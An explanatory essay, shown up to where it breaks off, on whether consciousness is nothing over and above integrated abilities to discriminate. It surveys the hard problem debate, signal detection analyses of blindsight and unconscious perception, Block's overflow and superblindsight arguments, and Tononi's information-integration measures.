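# Is consciousness only the integration of abilities to discriminate, or something more?

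## The question and the terms it is asked in

Consciousness, in the sense philosophers argue about most, means having experiences, such as seeing red, feeling a pain or tasting lemon. Conscious creatures can also tell things apart and bring together what they have told apart in memory, thought and action. Some philosophers and neuroscientists hold that being conscious is only a matter of having enough abilities of this sort, joined closely enough. Others hold that experience is something more. The dispute goes back to Descartes, but much of its present vocabulary dates from after 1949, when the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that the mind is a second thing inside the body.

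Suppose a cook sorts tomatoes, putting the red ones in one bowl and the green ones in another. An hour later she remembers which bowl holds the ripe ones, can tell a guest, and reaches for that bowl when she makes a salad. Other people can watch her do this and test how well she does it. The ripe tomatoes also look a certain way to her. The argument is over whether that look is anything more than what she can do.

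In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, the philosopher Frank Jackson (1982) imagined a man called Fred, whose case suggests that how a colour looks is distinct from the ability to discriminate it. Fred sorts a batch of ripe tomatoes, which all look the same red to everyone else, into two groups. If someone blindfolds him, shuffles the tomatoes and has him sort them again without the blindfold, he makes the same two groups. He says the two colours differ as much as yellow and blue do, and physiologists find that his visual system separates two bands of wavelengths within the red as sharply as ours separates yellow from blue. After learning what Fred can do and how he does it, the investigators would still like to know what the extra colour looks like.

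Jackson used that remaining wish to argue against physicalism (the view that everything is physical), but one can accept the example without accepting the argument. He also compared people who doubt Fred's extra colour with the blind villagers in an H. G. Wells story, who treat a visitor's eyesight as a knack for winning fights and staying out of ditches. Someone who thinks experience consists entirely of abilities can agree that the villagers are wrong, and say that they have noticed only a few of the things sight lets a person do.

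### Abilities, functions and experience

To discriminate between two things is to respond differently to them because they differ. The ability to do this persists when it isn't being used, so a cook still has it while she is asleep. Integration joins many discriminations in one system, so that each can affect the others and the whole system. For example, a tomato's colour, its smell and the cook's plan for dinner all affect which tomato she picks up. Theories differ on how to measure integration.

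In biology, "function" often means what an organ is for. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, uses the word more broadly, for any causal role that something plays in producing behaviour, whether or not evolution or a designer gave it that role. In this sense, a state's function consists of its causes, its effects and the abilities it gives its owner.

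Experience, or phenomenal consciousness, is harder to define without taking sides. The usual formula, from a 1974 essay by Thomas Nagel, is that a state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. This helps only readers who already have the idea. Defining consciousness by its causal role would assume that one side of the dispute is right. In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel therefore defines it by examples, as one might explain "furniture" by pointing to tables and lamps and ruling out sinks and vacuum cleaners. His positive examples include the sight of black text on a page, a tune imagined in the head, fright after a near-accident on the road, and dreams. His negative examples include the growth of fingernails, the unexercised disposition to answer "twenty-four" when asked "six times four",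 and the response to a picture that appears for a few milliseconds before another display masks it. Phenomenal consciousness is the most obvious feature that the first group has and the second lacks. The definition leaves open whether that feature is physical, private, or simple.

Knowing one's multiplication tables is an ability, and a masked picture can influence what a person does later, but most people would not say that a single ability or response like these is enough for an experience. So anyone who says that consciousness is made of abilities has to mean abilities that are in use and suitably joined together.

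### The easy problems and the hard one

Chalmers's paper gave the dispute the vocabulary that most later authors use. He observed that people apply the word "consciousness" to many different things, and he listed seven that he thought science could explain by its ordinary methods:

- discriminating and categorising what is in the surroundings, and reacting to it;
- integrating information within a cognitive system;
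- reporting mental states;
- having access to one's own internal states;
- focusing attention;
- controlling behaviour deliberately;
- being awake as opposed to asleep.

Chalmers called these the easy problems, though only in a relative sense, since he guessed that the details would take a century or two of difficult work. They are easy because each item is by definition a function. Being able to report one's internal states, for example, is simply having a certain capacity, so once a scientist has specified a mechanism that provides it, there is nothing left to explain. Similarly, Chalmers says, someone who accepted that DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on, but complained that nobody had explained how it is a *gene*, would have misunderstood the word.

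Chalmers does not think the same reply works for experience. In his view, someone who accepts a full account of how the cook's brain discriminates red, integrates it with everything else and reports it can still ask why any of this comes with a feel, without making a mistake about words. He calls this further question the hard problem. He allows that experience may turn out to have a function, but claims that explaining the function would not automatically explain the experience.

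Discrimination and integration are the first two items on Chalmers's list of easy problems. In his terms, asking whether consciousness is only the integration of abilities to discriminate therefore means asking whether a hard problem would remain once the easy ones were solved.

Some philosophers don't accept the division. Baetu examines three ways of drawing it: by whether a phenomenon has a functional definition, by the puzzle of why experience accompanies the functions, and by appeal to first-person data. He argues that none of them cleanly separates consciousness from phenomena that mechanisms explain. Daniel Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, calls the hard problem a chimera because he thinks nothing is left to explain once we have explained the abilities.

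### What "over and above" means

Both sides keep using the phrase "over and above", which an ordinary case illustrates. In *Descartes' myth*, Ryle (1949) describes a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries, laboratories and offices, and then asks where the University is. The visitor expects one more building, but the University is just the way everything he has already seen is organised.

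The relation here is entailment. Given the colleges, staff and students, and how they admit, teach and examine people together, it follows that there is a university. The technical name for this kind of dependence is supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on supervenience uses an image from Saul Kripke, in which God has nothing more to do once he has fixed the underlying facts. By contrast, X is something over and above Y if the full facts about Y leave open whether X is present.

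The full facts have to include the organisation, because the same people and buildings would not make a university if nobody worked together. They may also have to include facts about things outside the object itself. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a perfect counterfeit dollar bill, which has the same ink in the same places as a real one but is still counterfeit because of who printed it.

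"Leave open" can mean two things, and much of the dispute about consciousness depends on the difference. Chalmers (2002) sets them out in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*. Let P stand for all the physical facts and Q for some fact about experience, such as that the cook is seeing red. In his usage, P *implies* Q if a perfect reasoner who knew P could work out Q without further evidence. P *necessitates* Q if P cannot possibly hold without Q, whether or not anyone could work that out. In the university case both hold. Someone might think that the physical facts necessitate experience but do not imply it, so that they guarantee the experience although no amount of reasoning from them would reveal it. Experience would then be puzzling, but it would not be something over and above the physical, because "over and above" is a claim about the world rather than about what can be known.

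Peter van Inwagen complained in 1994 that philosophers rely on the phrase "nothing over and above" without ever explaining it. Some philosophers count one thing as something over and above another whenever the two are distinct, however tightly they go together. The definition by entailment is also too broad. Two and two make four whatever Sara is wearing, so the facts about her T-shirt entail it, and by this definition arithmetic is nothing over and above her T-shirt. This flaw matters little here, because it is not a necessary truth that a particular cook is seeing red.

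### Five positions

Two questions divide the parties. One concerns explanation and the other what exists.

| Position | Is there anything to explain beyond the abilities? | Is there anything in the world beyond them? |
|---|---|---|
| Reductionist | No. | No. |
| Identity materialist | Yes: which physical or functional state an experience is. | No further property or thing, only the states that underlie the abilities. |
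| Property dualist | Yes. | Yes: a further property of physical things. |
| Substance dualist | Yes. | Yes: a further thing, which has the experiences. |
| Illusionist | Only why experience seems to have phenomenal properties. | No. Nothing has those properties. |

Reductionists say that whoever knows everything about the functions already knows everything there is to know about consciousness, so there is no separate question to ask. Chalmers calls this view type-A materialism in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, and stresses that it is stronger than the claim that consciousness is identical with some function.

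Identity materialists (Chalmers's type B) accept the separate question and expect science to answer it. *Sensations and Brain Processes* (J. J. C. Smart, 1959) is a classic statement of the view. Lightning is the same thing as an electrical discharge, even though the word "lightning" does not mean "electrical discharge" and people used it long before anyone knew about electricity. In the same way, Smart argued, someone who reports an after-image is reporting a brain process, even though the words do not mean that and the speaker may know nothing about brains.

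The second row of the table needs a qualification, because a brain process is not itself an ability. Suppose a creature had all the cook's abilities but through quite different processes. If seeing red is strictly the human brain process, that creature does not see red, so experience is something more than the abilities, though still nothing more than the physical. Identity materialists avoid this result if they identify seeing red with a functional state instead. An author can therefore hold that experience goes beyond the abilities without holding that it goes beyond the physical.

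Both kinds of dualist cross the second. Chalmers defends a form of property dualism on which experience is a basic feature of the world, like mass or charge, and laws of nature tie it to physical processes. On this view, ordinary physical systems have an additional property, but there is no soul. Descartes believed in an additional *thing*, a mind that could go on existing after the body died. Whether a further property involves a substance in the older, Aristotelian sense is a separate question. The list could be longer, since Chalmers counts six types of view, including one on which experience is the inner nature of the things that physics describes only by their structure and behaviour.

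The illusionist philosopher Keith Frankish accepts that conscious experiences are real, according to Closer To Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism*, a summary he has checked. He denies that they have phenomenal properties, the private inner versions of colours, sounds and tastes. *Illusionism and its place in contemporary philosophy of mind* (Frankish and Sklutova, 2022) treats these properties as the central question. Frankish thinks the brain represents its own states as having such properties, but that nothing has them. On his view, a cook who sees a tomato really is in a conscious state, but she is wrong if she thinks that an inner redness belongs to that state.

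### Reducing a thing and denying it

To reduce something is to show that the facts about it follow from facts about other things. What has been reduced still exists, as genes do now that biologists have explained them by DNA. To deny something is to say that it does not exist, as biologists did with the vital spirit that some of their predecessors had used to explain growth and reproduction. It is fairly easy to tell reduction from denial in cases like these, because people agree on what the word has to cover. Whatever stored and transmitted hereditary information would count as the gene, and DNA does that.

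There is no such agreement about "experience." Suppose someone says that seeing red is a rich capacity to discriminate, remember and report. If the word only ever referred to abilities, this theory reduces experience to abilities without denying that it exists. If the word refers to a look that the tomato has for the cook, and that look is something more than her abilities, the theory keeps the word but denies that what it referred to exists. Which description is right depends on what the word meant before the theory was proposed, and that is what is in dispute.

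Chalmers takes it the second way, and in his 1995 paper he treats equating experience with a capacity to discriminate and report as denying the phenomenon. In 2002 he says that the eliminativist (who holds that consciousness does not exist) and the analytic functionalist (who holds that it exists and defines it by its functions) differ only in terminology, since both grant people the same functional capacities and nothing more. W. V. Quine, who was not arguing for a further ingredient, also thought the choice mattered little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, he asked whether physicalism repudiates pain and anger or is a theory of them, and concluded that the distinction is unreal. Ryle expected readers to accuse him of denying well-known facts about mental life, and to dismiss as subterfuge his reply that he was only correcting the logic of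 the words.

Identity materialists hope to avoid all this by accepting that experience needs explaining and then identifying it with physical or functional states. In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, James Tartaglia thinks they cannot, because if physicalism is true, phenomenal consciousness is an illusion. He sees no tenable position between illusionism and giving up physicalism, and he gives up physicalism. Schwitzgebel tries to keep a middle position open by defining consciousness by example. His definition requires only the obvious feature that dreams and headaches share and fingernail growth lacks, and it lets people wonder, at least for a moment, how that feature relates to any function. If someone later showed that the feature is a function, that would be a discovery about experience, and nobody would have to conclude that experience had never existed.

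## Discriminating with and without awareness

To find out whether people can discriminate things without experiencing them, an experimenter has to separately measure what they can tell apart and what they say they see. The two are easy to confuse, and distinguishing them makes several famous results look different.

### Measuring an ability to discriminate

Suppose an experimenter shows the cook two patches of red and asks which is more orange. She will be right about half the time by luck if the patches hardly differ, and always if they differ a lot. The *just noticeable difference* is the difference at which she reaches a chosen score in between, usually 75%. Despite the name, she need not notice anything in the everyday sense. She might score 60% on patches that she insists look identical.

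She can do this because the task is a *forced choice*, meaning she has to pick a patch even if she thinks she is guessing. If the experimenter instead asks whether she sees any difference, her answer also depends on how sure she likes to be before saying yes. Signal detection theory separates her ability to tell the patches apart from her willingness to say yes.

In the theory's simplest version, each look at a display gives the observer some amount of evidence that a stimulus is there. The amount varies from one look to the next, even when nothing is there, because eyes and brains are noisy. Over many trials, the amounts form one bell curve for blank displays and another, centered on a higher value, for displays with a stimulus. The observer's *sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Her *criterion* is the amount of evidence she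 requires before she reports a stimulus.

An experimenter can work out both from two proportions. The hit rate H is how often she says yes when there is a stimulus, and the false-alarm rate F is how often she says yes when there is none. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For 84% it is about 1, for 16% about −1, and for 0.14% about −3. A criterion c of zero favours neither answer, and a positive one favours "no". Here are two observers watching for a faint flash:

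| Observer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 0 |
| Cautious | 16% | 0.14% | −1 − (−3) = 2 | 2 |

The neutral observer reports 84 of every 100 flashes and the cautious one reports 16, although they are equally sensitive. If half the trials are blank, the neutral observer is right 84% of the time and the cautious one only 58%, so the percentage of correct answers would badly underrate the cautious observer's sensitivity.

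Suppose the flash always comes in one of two intervals, and each observer must say which one. They can choose the interval that gave more evidence, so how cautious they are no longer matters. The difference between two noisy samples has a standard deviation of √2, so the proportion correct is the area under a standard bell curve below d′/√2, or 1.41, which is about 92% for both observers.

So the cautious observer denies seeing 84% of the flashes, yet 92% of the time she can say when the flash came. Both figures follow from a single signal and a high criterion, and she may have had a faint experience every time, though someone who knew only the figures might well conclude that she perceives most flashes unconsciously. The philosophers Phillips and Block, who debated unconscious perception in print, discuss this as the "problem of the criterion", which had already cast doubt on much early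 psychological work.

### Blindsight

The best-known evidence for discrimination without experience comes from people with damage to the primary visual cortex (V1), the area at the back of the brain that receives most of the signals from the eyes. Damage on one side leaves a person apparently blind on the opposite side of the visual field. According to *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*, Pöppel, Held and Frost were the first to show that such patients could locate lights in the blind area when asked to guess.

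The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues then studied a patient known as D.B., who said he saw nothing on his left. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes the tests. When D.B. moved his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, they landed only roughly in the right place. He was much more accurate when he reached with a finger, especially with larger targets. He could also tell an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one well above chance, and did better with bigger figures. Weiskrantz's group called this ability blindsight.

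Most later work concerns G.Y., who lost nearly all of V1 in his left hemisphere in a traffic accident when he was eight. He recalled walking into lamp-posts on his right as a boy. In the laboratory, he can discriminate facial expressions and directions of movement on that side, and in some conditions he gets the direction right almost every time.

The argument from blindsight runs as follows:

1. G.Y. can discriminate things in his blind field.
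2. He has no experience of those things.
3. If being able to discriminate something were enough for experiencing it, he would experience them.
4. So being able to discriminate something is not enough for experiencing it.

Weiskrantz concluded that, in general, we cannot tell from how well someone performs whether they are aware of what they are responding to. The reasoning is valid, and the third premise only states the view being criticized. The second premise is the one people dispute, because the evidence for it is mostly G.Y.'s own report.

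### Is blindsight faint sight?

Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that G.Y. has experiences in his blind field, but that they are so weak and odd that he rarely counts them as seeing, and that he sets a very high criterion for reporting them. Azzopardi and Cowey measured this criterion, c, at about 2 when G.Y. answered yes or no and about 0 in a forced choice, which makes him very like the cautious observer in the table. For moving stimuli, his sensitivity was also consistent across the two kinds of test, as one would expect if both relied on a single signal.

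Different instructions change what G.Y. reports, as we would expect if a high criterion explains his denials. Stoerig and Barth flashed a bright white patch at many places in his blind field and told him to press a button when he saw something. He hardly ever pressed it. When they repeated the test but told him to press when he was *aware* of something, he responded over large parts of the field. In another experiment, a black disc flashed in one of two intervals, and G.Y. knew in advance where it would be. At two positions he picked the correct interval 98% and 97% of the time, reported awareness on 65% and 62% of trials, and said he was "seeing a lot".

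Studies of other patients give some support. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, replicated the usual findings with a patient called G.R., then found evidence that her discriminations did not reflect unconscious vision. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, from 2026, reviews studies in which blindsight seems to disappear once patients can choose among four grades of clarity instead of "seen" and "not seen", though it does not rule blindsight out. Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025), in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, tested eight people who were blind in part of the visual field after brain damage. All eight reported some experience or sensation in the blind area. Four did so on more than a tenth of trials, including one who described a "feeling of movement" but "no vision". The other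 four did so rarely, and some of their reports came when their eyes had strayed towards the picture.

The philosopher Matthias Michel and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau don't think a vague sensation of this kind helps Phillips. In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, they accept that G.Y. is sometimes aware of fast, high-contrast stimuli. But he can't work out whether a line was horizontal or vertical from a feeling that *something* happened. If that feeling is all he experiences and he still gets the orientation right, he is discriminating orientation without experiencing it. Awareness and discrimination can be only loosely connected, as in a patient called S.L., whom Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) tested on colour, contrast, orientation and motion in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*. By Michel and Lau's account, she performed at chance in four of five tasks while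 reporting awareness more than half the time.

They also point to an experiment by Persaud and colleagues, who showed G.Y. weaker stimuli on his good side so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. Phillips replies that equal scores need not come from similar experiences. A colour-blind driver can read a traffic light by the lamp's position, and someone who can see colour but not shape can read it by its colour. If the experiences differ, G.Y. may well apply a stricter criterion for reporting awareness to the stranger ones on his blind side.

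G.Y.'s bets on his answers are evidence against a general reluctance to commit himself. He was as willing to bet high on the blind side as on the good side, so he apparently knew that he was doing well on the blind side too. But his high bets matched his correct answers less closely there than on the good side. Michel and Lau conclude that he could not tell on which trials he was right, even after years of living with the condition and taking part in similar experiments.

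Phillips faces a further difficulty with stationary stimuli, for which G.Y. does better in forced choice than his yes-or-no answers would predict, even after the correction by √2. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found a similar gap in two macaques with V1 damage on one side, but none for faint stimuli on the animals' healthy side. Phillips thinks that G.Y.'s criterion varies from trial to trial, which would lower his measured sensitivity in yes-or-no tests but not in forced choice. Michel and Lau accept that it may vary, but ask why it would vary for stationary stimuli and not for moving ones. They suggest that people normally anchor their criterion to what they experience, and that G.Y. has nothing to anchor it to when a stimulus is still.

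The dispute stems from a disagreement about what a criterion is. Phillips thinks it is a standard for answering, which patients use to decide whether an experience they have had deserves a yes. Michel and Lau think there may also be a *perceptual* criterion, a level of activity in the visual system below which there is no experience. They point out that neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is around, without causing faint experiences of elephants. If damage to V1 leaves G.Y.'s signals below the perceptual criterion, he could discriminate with them and experience nothing. Michel and Lau cite studies in which changing the activity of V1 neurons in mice shifted the animals' criterion with little effect on sensitivity, which suggests that not every shift of criterion is a decision about how to answer.

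Phillips prefers his account because it needs only one kind of criterion. Hits and false alarms cannot decide between the two accounts, since both can predict the same results. *Better methods won't achieve consensus* makes a similar point about the whole dispute, arguing that better measurement will not end it while researchers disagree about how sensitivity and bias relate to consciousness. Still, the evidence favours Phillips for moving stimuli, where he can point both to agreement between the two tests and to G.Y.'s own reports. Michel and Lau have the better case for faint stationary stimuli, because a patient who reports awareness on 3% of trials gives little sign of experiencing the particular features he discriminates.

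Even matching performance depends on an assumption that a reductionist might reject. Schwitzgebel, in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, compares it to asking whether height helps in basketball while controlling for bone length, when taller people just are people with longer bones. If being conscious of something consists in having a strong enough signal, holding the signal constant removes the thing under study. Michel and Lau answer that blindsight shows signal strength and consciousness can be separated, but Schwitzgebel finds this too simple.

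### People with undamaged brains

Many psychologists believe that healthy people also discriminate things they are not aware of. In *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, Peters and Lau (2015) surveyed researchers and found that 94% believed in subliminal processing, but 64% thought nobody had demonstrated it convincingly. Peters and Lau then tested for it with a method that avoids yes-or-no answers.

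On each trial an observer saw two intervals of flickering noise. One also contained a striped patch, shown briefly and tilted left or right. The observer judged the tilt in both intervals and bet on the judgement that felt more reliable. In the interval without a patch, the judgement could only be a guess. So an observer who discriminated tilt without awareness should have judged the real patch correctly more often than chance, but bet on the two intervals equally often.

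Nine people took part, three of them in two versions of the experiment, and none showed this pattern. As soon as they could judge the tilt at all, they also tended to bet on the interval with the patch. When they were right about the tilt 75% of the time, they bet on that interval about 69% of the time. This shortfall need not reflect a lack of insight, because Peters and Lau found the same shortfall in a mathematical model that used its information perfectly. It arises because comparing two judgements involves noise from both intervals, while judging the tilt involves noise from only one.

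A good bet might come from a non-visual hunch, which Peters and Lau count as awareness. In a control experiment they asked which interval looked more *visible*, and the results were much the same. Either way, their measure of awareness is itself an ability to discriminate between a judgement based on something and a pure guess. The experiment shows that two abilities occur together in healthy observers, but it cannot show whether experience consists in having both.

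People also miss things in plain view. In studies of *inattentional blindness*, someone busy with a demanding task fails to report a large and unexpected object, such as a person in a gorilla suit who walks through a basketball game. Many researchers conclude that such people don't see the object at all. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), by Nartker, Firestone and colleagues including Phillips, reports five experiments that tested this conclusion with about 25,000 people.

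In the first experiment, 374 people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared at one side for a fifth of a second. About 29% said afterwards that they had noticed nothing unusual. When asked, 63.6% of them correctly guessed which side the line had been on (d′ = 0.51). A later experiment also asked people how confident they were, and even the 204 who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group (d′ = 0.34). In the last experiment, a coloured shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges. Those who denied noticing the shape could still identify its colour and shape slightly better than chance, but not its side.

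Some people in the last experiment were shown no extra shape, which let the researchers measure bias as well. Of the people shown a shape, 71% said they had noticed something, compared with 7% of those shown none. The criterion was 0.45, so people as a group leaned towards saying no.

These effects are small and were measured across groups. A score of 63.6% would also result if about 27% of the people who denied noticing the line knew where it was and the rest guessed. Each person could contribute only one trial, because the line would no longer be unexpected on a second, so the experiments cannot show what any one person perceived. Nartker and colleagues accept that unconscious processing could explain the scores. They favour faint awareness as the explanation because people gave the answers deliberately, and they think we should treat deliberate judgements about a stimulus as conscious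 unless there is a reason not to. Phillips (2021) defends that starting point at length in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*. Michel, in *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception*, objects that many procedures set too high a bar for classifying a perception as unconscious.

Work from 2026 has mainly made the standards stricter. Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing power for detecting awareness*, warn that many tests of awareness have too little statistical power, so a supposedly unconscious effect may come from people who were aware of the stimulus. *Early Responses to Nonconscious Fear-Conditioned Faces* shows how slight such awareness can be. Its 40 participants detected masked faces with a d′ of only 0.19, though there was strong evidence that this was above zero. Their criterion was about 2.1.

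The better evidence for unconscious processing now comes from *priming*, in which one stimulus changes the response to another. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach*, showed six people a small arrow for an eightieth of a second, followed by a larger arrow that masked it. People responded faster to the large arrow when the small one had pointed the same way. After thousands of trials each, three of the six showed an effect consistent with unconscious priming when the large arrow came soon after the small one. This conclusion assumes that asking people directly about the small arrow was at least as sensitive a test as timing their responses to the large one. If that assumption holds, a person's visual system can respond differently to left and right arrows even when the person cannot say which way the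 arrow pointed. This is discrimination only in a minimal sense, and much less than G.Y. can do.

### Seeing more than one can report

Some philosophers think that people can also experience more than they can use. They start from experiments that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960. He flashed a grid of letters, for example three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People said that they had seen all the letters, but could name only four or five before the rest faded. In another version of the task, a high, middle or low tone just after the grid vanished signalled which row to name, and people could name about three of its four letters. They didn't know in advance which row they would have to name, so about three letters in *every* row, or about nine of the twelve, must have been available when the tone sounded. If the tone came a second after the grid vanished, most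 of the advantage over naming letters from the whole grid was gone.

Ned Block takes seriously people's reports that they saw all the letters, and the tone experiment shows that detailed information about nearly all of them briefly survived. Working memory, which holds the items a person can think about and report at once, has room for about four. Block concludes that people experience the specific shapes of nearly all the letters but can get only some of them into working memory, so experience "overflows" what they have access to.

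Block's opponents reply that people experience only the gist, a grid of letters with perhaps a few particular ones. Details of the other letters stay in an unconscious store until the tone directs attention to a row. On this view, people say that they saw letters everywhere because they did experience a grid of letters. Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Sid Kouider found some support for this view when they replaced a few letters in such a grid with letter-like shapes, such as flipped letters. People often failed to notice and believed that they had seen only real letters. Block can answer that they experienced the odd shapes and then misjudged or forgot them. Phillips has proposed a third reading, in which the tone comes early enough to affect the experience itself. In that case, the results of separate trials with different tones don't show that people experienced nine letters at once.

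If Block is right, people experience more than they report, and more than they could report all at once. Their experience would not clearly exceed their abilities, because someone who hears no tone could still have named any one row if a tone had sounded. Similarly, a person may be able to catch any one of three balls but not all three at once. Overflow is therefore a serious problem for a theory that equates experience with whatever has reached working memory. A reductionist can avoid the problem by counting information that is ready for use, even if the person never uses it, but then has to explain why this readiness brings experience when the unexercised ability to multiply six by four does not. A reductionist who accepts the gist reply does not have to explain this.

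### Superblindsight

Block calls a state *access-conscious* if its content is available for reasoning, for report and for the control of action. On his reading, Sperling's subjects have experience that goes beyond access. In 1995 Block had already imagined the reverse case, access without experience.

Real blindsight patients usually need someone to prompt them. Block asks us to imagine a "superblindsighter" who has learned to prompt himself. The thought that there is an X on his left comes to him much as the answer to a problem sometimes pops into one's head. He believes it, mentions it and acts on it. But he says that knowing about this X is different from *seeing* an X on his right. Block claims only that this description makes sense, not that such people exist. If it does make sense, access to visual information is distinct from visual experience.

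A reductionist can accept the conclusion of the argument from blindsight, because the reductionist's claim is about many abilities joined together, and G.Y. lacks several of those that go with ordinary sight. His bets show that he is worse at telling good judgements from bad ones on the blind side than on the sighted side. In another experiment he had to name the quadrant of his blind field where a striped patch did *not* appear. With high-contrast patches he wrongly chose the patch's actual position 62% of the time, almost as often as when his task was to find it (64%). Whatever information he had about the patch's position, he could not use it to choose the other quadrant. Phillips also attributes this result to caution, since G.Y. may have picked the stronger signal as usual unless he was sure that he saw the patch.

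Many authors add that patients make no spontaneous use of what they discriminate. The psychologist Anthony Marcel remarked that a thirsty patient will not reach for a glass of water in his blind field. Phillips doubts that this shows a lack of experience. A person who is too cautious to say that a glass is there would also be too cautious to reach for it, and everyone experiences things they do nothing about, such as the hum of a computer fan. T.N., a patient with damage to V1 on both sides, walked down a cluttered corridor without help and avoided the obstacles.

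The nearest thing to a real superblindsighter may have been Helen, a monkey whose primary visual cortex Weiskrantz had removed. Nicholas Humphrey, who worked with her as Weiskrantz's student, describes her in *Phenomenal consciousness*. She seemed completely blind when he met her. Within hours of when he began playing with her and offering her treats, she was reaching for pieces of apple in his hand. Seven years later she could run around a complicated arena, avoid the obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor. She plainly used visual information without waiting for a prompt. Nobody could ask her whether she also had visual experiences, and the two sides will disagree about whether she did.

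Daniel Dennett replied to Block that the imagined case is convincing only because the superblindsighter knows so little. An X on the left is very little information compared with what a glance at a kitchen provides. Suppose that he also knew, just as promptly, the colour, texture, distance and movement of everything on his left, could compare any of it with what was on his right, found some of it beautiful, and flinched when something flew at him. If he then said that he saw nothing there, we would find it much harder to believe him, or even to understand why he would say it. For Dennett, the difference between blindsight and sight is how much a person can discriminate and how widely this affects what else they do.

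Block's defenders can insist that even this enriched patient might have no visual experience, but blindsight no longer supports them, because no known patient is like that. They are relying on the claim that all the abilities could be present without the experience. This is the idea behind the philosopher's "zombie", a creature that does everything we do but experiences nothing.

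## What integration adds to many separate discriminations

Dennett's reply to Block combined how much a person can discriminate with how widely each discrimination affects the rest of what the person does. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi gives two examples that separate these factors.

### A photodiode and a camera

A person in front of a screen says "light" when it is lit and "dark" when it is not. A photodiode (a simple light sensor) facing the same screen beeps whenever it is lit. Both detect the light equally well, but presumably only the person sees anything. In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi (2004) explains the difference by the number of alternatives each can distinguish. The photodiode has two states, while the person would enter a different state for every frame of every film that anyone could make. When she sees plain light, she rules out all of those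 frames as well as darkness.

Information theory measures this by *entropy*, the uncertainty about which state a system is in. If the states have probabilities p, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die about 2.59 bits. The photodiode also has 1 bit if the screen is lit half the time.

Tononi's second example is a camera whose chip consists of a million photodiodes. The chip has 2^1,000,000 possible states, or a million bits, and it too would enter a different state for every frame of every film. "Yet nobody would believe that the camera is conscious," Tononi writes. Each photodiode responds to its own spot of light and has no effect on the others, so nothing in the chip depends on more than one of its million discriminations. If someone cut the chip into a million pieces, the camera would work just as well, whereas cutting the connections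 in a person's brain is disastrous.

*The Problem with Phi*, a 2015 critique, objects that only Tononi's intuition supports the first step. The objection is fair, because a photodiode also lacks memory, a body and desires, and any of these might be what matters. The camera example is more useful because it shows that counting the things a system can tell apart is a poor way to find out whether a single system is telling them apart.

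### Measuring integration

An early measure of integration compares the parts of a system with the whole. Add up the entropies of the parts, then subtract the entropy of the whole:

I = H(X₁) + H(X₂) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X).

Two units that are each on half the time have 1 bit of entropy each. If they are independent, the pair has four equally likely states, or 2 bits, so I = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If they are locked together, so that both are on or both are off, the pair has only two states, or 1 bit, so I = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. With n locked units, the individual entropies add up to n bits while the whole still has 1, so I = n − 1. A million locked photodiodes would therefore have an integration of 999,999 bits but still distinguish only light from dark.

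In the formula, the entropies of the parts add up to n bits as long as each unit is on half the time, so each bit of integration lowers the entropy of the whole system by one bit. No system can maximize both its number of possible states and its integration, so a theory that requires plenty of both has to look for a compromise.

Tononi, Olaf Sporns and the biologist Gerald Edelman devised a measure for this, which they called complexity. *Using Pareto optimality to explore the topology and dynamics* describes it as high when small groups of units are nearly independent and larger groups are increasingly dependent. For every group size k, one takes the fraction k/n of the whole system's integration, subtracts the average integration of groups of that size, and adds up the results. Here are the values for four on/off units:

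| How the four units behave | Possible states | Integration (bits) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| The fourth is on when an odd number of the others are | 8 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Two separate locked pairs | 4 | 2 | 1.67 |
| All locked together | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

With so few units, the scores are close together. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* notes that in larger systems, complexity is low when the units are all independent or all synchronised, and peaks in between. A hundred fully synchronised units score 49.5, while a hundred units arranged as fifty independent pairs score about 842. A high score therefore rules out full synchrony but doesn't guarantee that the units form a single system.

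To calculate Φ ("phi"), the measure Tononi proposed in 2004, one divides a system into two parts, A and B, sends random noise from A into B, and measures in bits how much of the variation shows up in B. One then does the same from B to A and adds the two figures. Φ is this total for the division across which the least variation gets through, chosen after allowing for the sizes of the parts. Two units that copy each other have a Φ of 2 bits, one in each direction. The camera chip has a Φ of zero, and so do the fifty pairs, because they can be divided without splitting any pair.

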